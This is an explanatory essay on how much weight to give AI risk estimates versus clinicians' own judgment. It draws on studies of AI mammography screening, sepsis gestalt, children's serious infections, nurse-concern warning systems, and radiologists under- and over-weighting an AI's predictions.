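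The German panel recalled about four times as large a share of the women but found only slightly more cancers per flag. If many of the flagged women had cancers that further tests could find, a panel that recalled so many of them should have found more. The comparison is rough because the three studies used different AI systems, thresholds and populations, but it makes it less likely that the Scottish and Swedish panels were losing most of the AI's benefit. Also, all nine invasive cancers that only the German AI detected were of a type that usually grows slowly, and some might never have harmed the woman.

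How strongly a flag suggests cancer also depends on the threshold that triggers it. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI silently at two London services in 2023, using thresholds chosen with data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to raise the thresholds after about two weeks. A larger share of the flags would be false at such a time, so a panel that started to dismiss more of them would not be showing prejudice against the AI.

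### What the earlier images are worth

Aberdeen's senior readers recorded why they dismissed each flag. For 54% of the 1,290 women they did not recall, they cited no notable change from earlier mammograms. For another 30%, the marked area looked benign. Cancers tend to grow, so a spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is probably harmless. The AI was given only the current images, so its estimate could not reflect the spot's age. When a person has relevant information like this that the model lacks, it should count in the person's favour.

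Radiologists in Norway tested how much seeing a woman's earlier images changes the reading of a mammogram that AI rates as suspicious. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, selected 120 mammograms that two AI systems had both ranked among the most suspicious 5%, from women who remained free of cancer for up to six years. Two radiologists reviewed 60 with earlier images and 60 without. They rated 93% of the first group as normal, but 58% of the second. Under Norway's rules, any other rating sends a woman to a consensus meeting, so four women would have gone to one when the radiologists had earlier images, and 25 when they did not.

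The radiologists knew that none of these women had cancer, which probably made them more willing to call an odd-looking spot normal. The test also used only false alarms, so it could not show how often radiologists are reassured when a real cancer looks unchanged.

The London study suggests that earlier images can lead panels to wrongly overrule the AI. Panels overruled the AI's flags for 93 women who had cancer. Of these women, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women in the AI arm whose cases went to arbitration. The panels said the earlier images had changed their decision in 66% of the cases that had them (the paper's discussion gives 71%), so the images may have contributed to about half of the 93 errors. A slow-growing cancer can look much the same in two successive screening rounds, and the earlier readers may have missed it too.

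The gap between 75% and a half is less damning than it looks. Readers flag many more women at a first screen, when they have no earlier mammogram for comparison, so women without earlier images make up an unusually large share of the cases that reach a panel. Of all the women in Kelly and colleagues' study, 86% had been screened before, so 75% is not high by comparison. A fair test would take all the women with cancer whom the AI had flagged and compare how often panels overruled the flag when they had earlier images and when they did not.

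Earlier images can also be very helpful even when they contribute to most of a panel's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 AI flags include 40 cancers, and the marked spot looks unchanged from earlier images in 600 of the 960 harmless cases and 10 of the 40 cancers. A panel that dismisses every unchanged spot avoids 600 needless recalls and misses ten cancers. The women it dismisses have a 1.6% risk of cancer, compared with 4% for all the flagged women. Someone who examined only the ten missed cancers would find that earlier images had misled the panel every time.

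The real numbers are unknown because the Aberdeen data include the reasons for the dismissals but not the later cancers, and the published London results don't show how many of the 2,307 correct dismissals relied on earlier images. Until someone combines both kinds of information, it is reasonable to let an unchanged appearance lower the estimated risk without treating it as proof that there is no cancer. It should count for less if the AI has marked a single spot with a high score or if a human reader was also suspicious.

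The AI's record fits this account. Kelly and colleagues found that it did best at first screens, where the readers had no earlier images either. It flagged 7.1% of those women, compared with 11.8% for the first human readers, and detected at least as many cancers. At later screens it still detected the most cancers, but it also flagged the most women. Warren and colleagues and de Vries and colleagues both suggest giving the AI the earlier images too. Panels would then have less reason to dismiss a flag just because the spot was there three years ago.

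Programmes can also have radiologists consult the AI while reading mammograms instead of ruling on its flags afterwards. A German programme that did this found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Lund University reports that in a Swedish randomised trial, 82 interval cancers followed AI-supported screening and 93 followed standard double reading, a difference that could be due to chance.

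## When is a clinician's bedside impression better than a risk score?

A doctor at the bedside can notice things that nobody has entered in the patient's record. The patient's skin may be grey or blotchy, or he may be struggling for breath even though the monitor shows an acceptable breathing rate. If the patient is a small child, the doctor can see whether he laughs and hear how alarmed his parents are. A risk score computed from the record usually uses only the patient's age, medical history, vital signs (such as pulse and blood pressure) and any test results that have come back.

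Doctors call this overall impression clinical gestalt. It combines observations the score lacks with information the score also uses, such as monitor readings. A doctor who does better than a score may have noticed something extra or may have made better use of the same numbers.

### Sepsis in the first 15 minutes

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and can kill the patient. The early signs, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, have many other causes. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024) tested how well emergency physicians at an urban American teaching hospital recognised sepsis. A researcher asked the physician to rate the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100 at 15 and 60 minutes after a critically ill patient arrived. The study excluded injured patients, transfers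 from other hospitals and anyone with an obvious diagnosis, such as a cardiac arrest. It covered 2,484 encounters and 59 senior physicians, and 275 of the patients (11%) received a discharge diagnosis of sepsis.

The researchers compared these ratings with four points systems. SIRS and qSOFA are short checklists of warning signs, SOFA grades how badly several organs are working, and MEWS adds up points for abnormal vital signs and reduced consciousness. They also built a model with LASSO regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

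prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights).

The penalty λ pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, so the model keeps only inputs that reduce the error by more than the penalty on their weights.

The physicians' first ratings had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the LASSO model and 0.66 or 0.67 for the points systems. Waiting until 60 minutes made little difference. Taming the SRU's *Sniffing out Sepsis*, a review by emergency physicians in Cincinnati, reports that the physicians' 15-minute ratings had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 84.9% when treated as yes-or-no predictions. At those rates, the physicians would have identified about 227 of the 275 patients with sepsis and raised about 330 false alarms.

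The points systems were weak comparators. They weren't designed to detect sepsis in an emergency department, and a high SIRS or SOFA score indicates sepsis only if a doctor also suspects an infection. The researchers also had to calculate the scores from records that often lacked the necessary data. Morgenstern (2024) notes in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis* that at 15 minutes they had enough data to calculate MEWS for 59% of patients, SIRS for 7% and SOFA for 2%.

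The LASSO model is a fairer comparison, but the researchers fitted it to only 80% of their data, fewer than 2,000 encounters, including about 220 cases of sepsis. A hospital chain with far more records could probably build a better one.

The discharge diagnosis is also an uncertain standard. Morgenstern, who admits to disliking decision tools, looked at ten patients whom physicians had rated as unlikely to have sepsis but who later received the diagnosis. He suspects that most of them developed sepsis after leaving the emergency department, in which case the AUC understates the physicians' accuracy. But Taming the SRU says that the diagnosis counted only if the record marked it as present on admission.

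The physicians may also seem more accurate than they were, because their first suspicion may have influenced the diagnosis. Suppose 40 patients have the same borderline illness, and a physician suspects sepsis in 20 of them at random. Her note leads the ward doctors to order more tests for those 20 and take sepsis more seriously, so 12 of them leave with a diagnosis of sepsis, compared with six of the other 20. She suspected sepsis in 12 of the 18 patients with the diagnosis and eight of the 22 without it, which gives her suspicion a likelihood ratio of 1.8 even though she was guessing. In the real study, the median rating was 81 for patients with sepsis and 8 for the others. The first note is unlikely to account for a difference that large, but it could account for part of the physicians' lead over the LASSO model.

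A rating is also not the same as a treatment decision. All ten of those patients received antibiotics in the emergency department, so a low rating did not stop the physicians from treating them. The researcher's question may also have helped, since a physician who had been thinking about a blood clot might have considered sepsis only because of it.

According to The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast, the study's patients were ill enough to go straight to a resuscitation bay, and the hospital returned blood results within 15 minutes. People who look fairly well at first and deteriorate over the next day are harder to recognise, and the study has no data on how physicians or models would perform on them.

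### Predicting death from the record

A study in the Dutch city of Maastricht had the opposite result. In *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021) built a model that combines many small decision trees to predict which sepsis patients would die within 31 days. It used blood tests, vital signs and medical history from the first two hours in the emergency department. They trained it on 1,244 patients and tested it on another 100, where it had an AUC of 0.85. Four doctors specialising in acute internal medicine averaged 0.74.

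Of the 100 test patients, 13 died. The model flagged 12 of them and raised about 19 false alarms, while the doctors on average flagged about nine and raised about 23. The model did better on both kinds of error, but with so few deaths, missing one more would have lowered its sensitivity from 92% to 85%, and the difference in AUC between the model and at least one of the doctors could have been due to chance.

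However, the doctors never met the patients. They read the data in a simulated health record, and van Doorn and colleagues acknowledge that this may have understated the doctors' performance. The model may even have benefited from other doctors' bedside impressions, because its inputs included whether each blood test had a result, and doctors tend to order more tests for patients who worry them.

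The two studies are therefore compatible. Knack and colleagues asked physicians who could see the patient about his current condition, when the record held little information. The Dutch researchers asked doctors who could see only the record about survival over the following month, which depends heavily on factors such as age and kidney function that a formula can weigh consistently. Similarly, forecasters learned from the aircraft that flew into Hurricane Otis how strong the storm was, but not how strong it would become.

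### Language models and written cases

Recent comparisons with language models mostly use written cases. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians reached the right diagnosis in 92% of emergency cases and three versions of ChatGPT did so in 97% to 99%, although the paper found no clear evidence that the models were better diagnosticians. Newer models would probably do at least as well.

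Language models have also done well at triage, deciding how urgently each arriving patient needs care. *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), a French study of seven months of past cases, found that a language model agreed with the reference triage level better than the nurses had. Other researchers have found that language models tend to be too cautious. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation* cites large evaluations in which GPT-4 often recommended admitting patients whom emergency physicians would have sent home.

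A written case contains observations that a clinician has already made and thought worth recording, such as that a child is pale and unusually quiet. A model that diagnoses the case correctly has shown that it can interpret such observations, but a hospital would still need a person, or perhaps a camera, to make them.

The models also do worse when the information arrives bit by bit, as it does from a real patient. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models conversations between a nurse and a patient and asked for an urgency level at five points in each. They measured agreement with the correct levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger errors counting for more. The best model scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929. The models did much better with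 completed records.

The clinicians also had only the text, so their lead can't have come from seeing the patient. According to the paper, the models' estimates stayed tied to the patient's first complaint and didn't account for what came later. A language model generated 425 of the conversations and clinicians wrote the other 50, so none was a recording of a real visit. But the gap is so large that a hospital shouldn't rely on scores from completed records when it chooses a model for triage.

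### Gut feeling about a sick child

Serious infections are rare among the children family doctors see, and early on they can look like a cold. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues studied 3,890 children with an acute illness who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each visit, doctors recorded their clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they couldn't say why.

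Twenty-one of the children were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The most interesting cases are those where the two judgments conflicted. The doctors had judged 3,369 children not to be seriously ill, as this table shows.

| Doctor's gut feeling | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 2 | 44 |
| Nothing is wrong | 4 | 3,319 |

Clinicians had a gut feeling about two of the six children with a serious infection and 44 of the 3,363 without one, a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The feeling raised the estimated risk of serious infection from about 0.2% to about 4%. That is too low to justify invasive tests, but it does justify examining the child again or asking a colleague, provided that missing a serious infection is more than 22 times as bad as a needless second look. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend both steps, along with careful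 advice to the parents about what to watch for.

The likelihood ratio depends on only two children, so it is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 8 to 82). Even a ratio of 8 would be useful when the response takes so little effort. Among all 3,890 children, doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of the 21 with a serious infection and 107 of the others, which gives a similar ratio of 22. But doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra hospital tests may have found some infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

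Doctors didn't always act on a gut feeling. They initially sent home nine of the 21 children, including four they had such a feeling about. One of the four had pneumonia, which the doctor took for an asthma attack. The child was drowsy, didn't laugh, cried differently from usual and couldn't be consoled.

When the clinical impression was reassuring, drowsiness, not laughing and changed breathing all made a gut feeling that something was wrong more likely, while temperature had no effect. Parents' concern that the illness was different from earlier ones multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. This makes sense because parents who have known a child all his life have information that a doctor lacks after ten minutes with him.

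Staff at a Melbourne health service have since collected parents' concerns more systematically. Each time they measured a child's vital signs after triage, they first asked the parent, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?", as the researchers explain in InSight+ (2025). Parents answered yes in 4.7% of 189,708 responses, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver Concern Can Be Key to Identifying Critical Illness in Hospitalized Children* (2025). Monash Health's *Trust the parents* reports that a yes was more strongly associated with intensive care admission than any abnormal vital sign was.

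Staff recorded an answer for only about a third of the 73,845 visits, and they may have asked more often when a child looked ill. A parent's concern could also trigger the hospital's procedure for calling in more senior staff, which may have led to some of the admissions.

### A score with a hunch inside it

Emergency doctors often have to decide whether to scan a patient for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The scan exposes the patient to radiation, so doctors use rules such as the Wells score to avoid unnecessary scans. A patient with five or more points goes straight to the scan. Anyone with fewer has a blood test called D-dimer first, and needs a scan only if the result is positive.

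In *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems*, Medson, Yu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,566 emergency patients who were scanned for a blood clot, 17% of whom had one. If the record mentioned no rule and the patient had no D-dimer test, they assumed that the doctor had ordered the scan on a hunch. Of those scans, 15% found a clot. Clots were found in 19% of patients who qualified for a scan under the Wells score and 11% of those who were scanned without qualifying. Medson and colleagues concluded that clinicians should trust the rules.

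These figures don't support that conclusion very well. The researchers calculated a Wells score for every patient afterwards, so many people in the 15% group are also in the 19% group. The study also includes only patients whom a doctor decided to scan, so it has no information about those whom doctors correctly chose not to scan, and making that choice is a large part of clinical judgment. Even the 11% is above the 10% that Medson and colleagues describe as generally acceptable in the United States.

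The D-dimer results are better evidence against hunches. Doctors scanned 94 patients with a negative test and found clots in only three, all in small branches of the arteries. Doctors still debate whether clots there are worth treating. Some doctors had ordered the scan before the test result came back, but those who already had the result gained very little by scanning.

The Wells score itself relies on gestalt. It gives three points if the doctor thinks an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. The records rarely contained this judgment, so Medson and colleagues calculated the score in two ways. 844 patients had a high score when everybody received the three points, compared with 147 when only patients whose records mentioned an embolism as a possible diagnosis or referred to one of the rules received them. This one judgment can therefore decide the result for many patients,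 so the Wells score and gestalt are not fully independent methods to compare.

How well doctors make that judgment seems to depend on experience. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a review of the evidence, reports that experienced clinicians' overall impressions were about as accurate as the scores in a few studies, but that the accuracy of inexperienced doctors' impressions is uncertain.

### Turning nurses' worry into data

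Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than doctors do. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) notes that nurses often recognise a decline by intuition before they have measured anything. Such a worry can be hard to pass on. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that a nurse with a paper chart could flag a concern by putting a coloured sheet at the front or circling a value in red. Electronic records have no good equivalent, and colleagues rarely read the comments that nurses type into them.

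The CONCERN early-warning system doesn't require nurses to explain their concern about a patient. Nurses who are worried about a patient check him more often and at unusual times, and the record stores the time of every entry. CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk every hour and shows the whole team a green, yellow or red label.

Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues measured how much information the patterns in nurses' recording contain in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026). They used records of 63,285 intensive-care stays at American hospitals and tried to predict 12 hours ahead which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. By the time of the prediction, nurses had recorded the heart rate an average of 37.5 times for the patients who later deteriorated and 24.7 times for the others.

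| Model | AUC | Share of deteriorating patients flagged | Share of flagged patients who deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses made entries | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

How often nurses measured a patient was thus as useful for ranking patients as what they measured. The two together did better than either alone, as one would expect if nurses respond to things the vital signs don't capture. But the researchers also fitted the combined model's weights to the data, whereas MEWS uses fixed points, so part of the gain may have come from reweighting the vital signs. Even the combined model missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated.

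Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and colleagues tested CONCERN in a year-long randomised trial, published in 2025. It covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units in two health systems, and about half the stays were on units that used the system. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that patients on those units had a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They were also 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*. Getting patients into intensive care in time may explain the lower risk of death, in which case a hospital without free intensive-care beds might gain less.

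The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so the benefit could come partly from the display, the training or the extra attention. Wan and colleagues mention the display and the training as possible reasons. A reduction in deaths of more than a third is very large for a coloured label on a screen, so I expect a smaller effect elsewhere.

A hospital whose risk score depends on how often nurses check a patient has to be careful not to count the same worry twice. If a nurse checks a patient every half hour because he looks wrong to her, and his label turns red as a result, the label doesn't confirm her suspicion. A red label could also make the nurses check him more often, which could keep it red. And if the hospital told nurses to measure every patient once an hour, the frequency of checks would lose much of its information.

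### When gestalt adds information

A clinician's impression can improve on a risk score only if it distinguishes between patients who have the same score. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling*, a study of 8,394 children with coughs and other respiratory infections in England, came close to testing this. Doctors' gut feelings were associated with signs they had also recorded, such as pallor, wheezing and fast breathing. Once the researchers adjusted for such factors, a gut feeling no longer predicted which children would get worse and come back, so it would have added little to a score that included those signs. However, doctors prescribed more antibiotics and made more referrals for the children who worried them, which may have prevented some of them from getting worse.

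A clinician's impression can instead be one of the score's inputs. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for children in primary care that uses gut feeling, shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in children aged 1 to 2½. It has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%, so a child with none of these features is very unlikely to have a serious infection.

Worry is also more informative where it is unusual. The Flemish doctors had a gut feeling about only 3% of the children they saw. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found that neither helped much in predicting serious bacterial infections in a hospital emergency department, where many parents are frightened by the fever itself. Trainee paediatricians' gut feeling was especially weak. A clinician's sense that the illness would pass by itself was more useful, because it did predict that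 the child had no such infection.

The case for trusting a bedside impression is strongest in the first minutes, when the record is nearly empty and an experienced clinician is judging the patient's present condition. It is much weaker when she has only read the chart, or when the question is whether the patient will survive the next month. Knack and colleagues found that the physicians' lead lasted from 15 minutes to 60, but their hospital already had blood results at 15 minutes, so the wait may have added little to the record. When the score already includes the clinician's judgment, she should not add it again. For example, a doctor who gives a patient three Wells points because she suspects an embolism counts that suspicion twice if she then overrides a low total for the same reason.

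## Why do people give a model's estimate the wrong weight?

A doctor may have good evidence and still reach the wrong answer because she counts the same suspicion twice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured how well experts combine their own reading of a chest X-ray with an AI's. They had 227 professional radiologists assess X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford.

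The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which the AI did not receive.

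Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients once each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The last 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The two smaller groups matter most for this question because they show how the AI changed each radiologist's mind about the same patient.

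Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience. All five examined every X-ray together with the patient's history. A patient counted as having a condition if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. "Accurate" therefore means close to the specialists' judgment, which may sometimes have been wrong.

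### Closer to the AI but no closer to the panel

The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Combining its predictions perfectly with a radiologist's could have produced an AUC of 0.88.

When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's verdict, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

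Simple distrust of the AI is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists had read about its accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output before they started, and only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate. A bonus for accurate answers made no significant difference.

The average is flat because gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. The AI helped when it gave a condition a low probability, and when the radiologist had been unsure without it. It did harm when it gave an intermediate probability, and when the radiologist had already been confident that the condition was absent. The experiment had too few predictions above 80% to show whether high probabilities help or harm.

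The 78% figure depends heavily on whose opinion is used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants instead of the Mount Sinai panel, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The pattern of gains and losses was similar under either standard, so there is stronger evidence that radiologists failed to benefit from the AI than that the AI outperformed them.

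### One weight for each source

Under Bayes' rule, a radiologist should multiply her own odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues let each factor have its own weight:

odds with the AI = (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^*b* × (own odds without the AI)^*d*.

A radiologist who uses the right likelihood ratio and has *b* = *d* = 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading (automation neglect). If *b* is larger, she gives it too much (automation bias).

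In the version that fitted the data best, the radiologists gave nearly full weight to their own readings (*d* = 0.88) but heavily discounted the AI's predictions (*b* = 0.26), so an AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 16 only doubled them.

People can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so she should ask how much more probable the AI's prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent, *given what she has already seen*. If she judges the ratio without taking into account what she has seen, she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence. This error is called signal dependence neglect, and the best-fitting version of the model included it. When the researchers assumed that the radiologists had allowed properly for the overlap between the AI's information and their own, the estimate of *b* rose to 0.53,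 but the model fitted much worse.

### Why double counting does more harm than neglect

The radiologists' choices implied that a needless follow-up was about half as bad as a missed condition, so they should have recommended follow-up at any risk above one in three. Suppose a radiologist puts the risk at 20% on her own, and the AI's prediction is four times as probable if the condition is present as if it is absent. The correct estimate is then 50%, so she should recommend follow-up. If she gives her own reading full weight but the AI a weight of only 0.26, she estimates 26% and doesn't recommend it. She has underused good evidence, but her decision is the same as it would have been without the AI.

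If the likelihood ratio is 16, the correct estimate is 80%. The radiologist only gets to 34%, but that is enough for her to recommend the follow-up. When she underweights the AI, her estimate always moves toward the correct one but stops short of it. If her estimate crosses the threshold for a follow-up, the correct estimate does too, so the AI can't make her decisions worse on average. It can do so for a radiologist who overweights it, because her estimate can cross the threshold when the correct one doesn't.

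This guarantee holds only if the radiologist gives full weight to her own reading. If that weight, *d*, is 0.88 and the AI's prediction is completely uninformative, a radiologist who puts the risk at 32% would raise her estimate to 34% and order a needless follow-up. This matters only for cases very close to the follow-up threshold.

Ignoring the overlap can do harm much further from the threshold. Suppose 15% of all patients have a cloudy area in the lung, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow of a kind that turns out to be a real cloudy area in 30 of 100 patients. She puts the risk at 30% and would not recommend a follow-up. For shadows like this, the AI usually gives a high probability when the cloudy area is real. It gives 40 of the 100 patients a middling probability of 30%, and only eight of those 40 have a cloudy area. The AI's 30% should therefore lower her estimate to 20%.

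But if she treats the AI as an independent source of evidence, she compares its 30% with the 15% for patients in general and takes it as evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4. This raises her estimate to 51%. With the experiment's weights of 0.26 and 0.88, her estimate still rises, to 37%, and she orders a follow-up that she would rightly have skipped without the AI.

The radiologists behaved this way. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their average estimate rose, although correctly combining the two readings would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by how ignoring the overlap would change the AI's likelihood ratio. The last column below shows how the distance between the radiologists' estimates and the panel's verdict changed when they saw the AI's estimate. That distance averaged 22 percentage points.

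| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence points | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The right way, but not too strongly | 25% | 9.5 points closer |
| The right way, but too strongly | 52% | 3.2 points further away |
| The wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points further away |

Together the three rows almost exactly cancel out, which is why the AI made no difference on average.

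These calculations assume that a radiologist's reported probabilities reflect everything relevant she saw in the image. If they don't, some apparent errors in combining evidence may come from observations those probabilities left out. That could explain some underweighting, but not why seeing the AI's predictions made her less accurate in so many cases.

Radiologists also differed a lot, and 48% of them became more accurate on average when they saw the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data to find out who gained, this time scoring each of 15 findings as right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in that match. The link was too weak to distinguish from chance in some subsets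 of the data, but it fits a fact-checking experiment's finding that people underweight an AI because they are overconfident in their own evidence, not because they distrust the AI.

### How much overlap is too much?

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of an AI's advice. In its model, the gain from showing someone an AI's estimate is the value of the estimate's new information minus the loss from misusing the estimate. Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

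Suppose an operator estimates the pressure in a tank by averaging ten equally good clues whose errors are unrelated. If each clue alone has an average squared error of 100, her estimate has one of 10. An AI averages four such clues, three of which are also hers. If she used the AI perfectly, she would have 11 different clues and an error of 9.1. Instead, she treats its estimate as independent of hers and weights the two by their number of clues, ten to four. The three shared clues then count twice, and her error rises to 10.2, which is worse than the 10 she had without the AI.

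If she already had only two of the AI's four clues, her error would be 9.2 and the AI would help her. Amin and colleagues prove that if a person has less than half of the AI's clues, its estimate helps even someone who ignores the overlap, however weak the AI is. They also prove that if she has more than half, a weak AI does harm, and the strength it needs to help her rises with the overlap.

In the model, people know how accurate the AI is and make only the one mistake. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, and the two mistakes can partly offset each other. If the operator gave the AI with three shared clues half the weight it seems to deserve, her error would be 9.7, slightly lower than on her own. Telling people to trust an AI more could therefore make their estimates worse unless they also know how much of its evidence they have already used.

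A more accurate AI does not necessarily overlap less with what a person already knows. Amin and colleagues argue that as long as the AI draws on the same kinds of data, each improvement adds clues the person already has and clues they lack in about the same proportion. A new sensor or access to the clinical history could change that proportion. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss. In their model, if people never learn to allow for the overlap, a sufficiently strong AI does better alone than with a person.

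### When the AI misses a cancer

Some experts make the opposite mistake and rely on the AI too much. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided and the same 60 again six weeks later with Lunit's AI, which marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose a set with many AI errors, including 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 women without cancer whom it had flagged.

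On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also searched less with the AI, fixing their gaze on the image 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that "reduced search effort" led to undetected cancers. But the difference is only about one fixation every half minute, so it probably explains only a small part of the drop in sensitivity.

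Earlier experiments had similar results. According to *The message matters*, older computer systems for marking mammograms made people less likely to miss a cancer that the system marked and more likely to miss one that it didn't. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

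A drop in accuracy when the AI is wrong does not by itself prove that people trust it too much. When a good AI marks nothing on a mammogram, the reader should lower her estimate of the chance of cancer, and she will then miss some of the cancers the AI misses. If we examine only the cases where the AI misled people, it will look harmful even if it is helpful overall, and the same is true of a woman's earlier mammograms.

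The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set, so the results can't show whether it would help in ordinary screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* reports that a week later the same journal, *Radiology*, published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

The order of the readings is another problem, because nobody read the mammograms a second time without the AI. The readers' typical recall rate fell from 71% to 39% for cancers the AI had missed, but it also fell from 79% to 61% for healthy women the AI had flagged. If readers had become less willing to recall anyone, both rates would have fallen. The first drop is much larger, so the AI probably contributed to it, but it may not have caused the full 32-point drop.

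When an AI marks nothing on a scan, searching the scan less thoroughly is a worse mistake than lowering one's estimate of the chance of cancer. A reader who searches thoroughly and then takes the AI's result into account has used two checks. If she searches less because the AI marked nothing, her own failure to find a cancer is weaker evidence than usual that there is none, and she may not realise it.

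### Doubting alarms while trusting silence

People can give too little weight to what an AI flags and, at the same time, trust it too much when it flags nothing. The panels in Stockholm recalled few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The readers whom Taib and colleagues tested were less willing to recall the healthy women an AI flagged than they had been without it, and they found far fewer of the cancers it missed.

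In hospitals, too, radiologists accept an AI's negative results more readily than its alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results but only 84% of its alarms.

Much of this difference may be justified. Suppose 170 of 1,000 scanned patients have a clot, the same share as in the study of hunches and the Wells score. For AI of this kind, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. It would give 266 patients a positive result, of whom 150 (56%) would have a clot, and 734 a negative result, of whom 714 (97%) would not. A radiologist should therefore doubt a positive result more than a negative one. On these figures, even accepting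 84% of positive results would be too many, although this particular AI may be better than the pooled average.

Experience can make people trust a model's alarms less than its silences by more than the figures justify. When an alarm sounds, the operator checks a particular compressor, and if she finds nothing there, she remembers a false alarm. When there is no alarm, she isn't prompted to check, so if a small leak escapes unnoticed, she never learns that the model missed it. After a year she may remember 50 false alarms and no missed leaks, even if there were several. In breast screening, a missed cancer may be discovered only years later, often by another doctor.

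The wish to save effort has the same effect. An alarm creates work, so a busy person has a reason to want the model to be right when it raises none. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it made four or more marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

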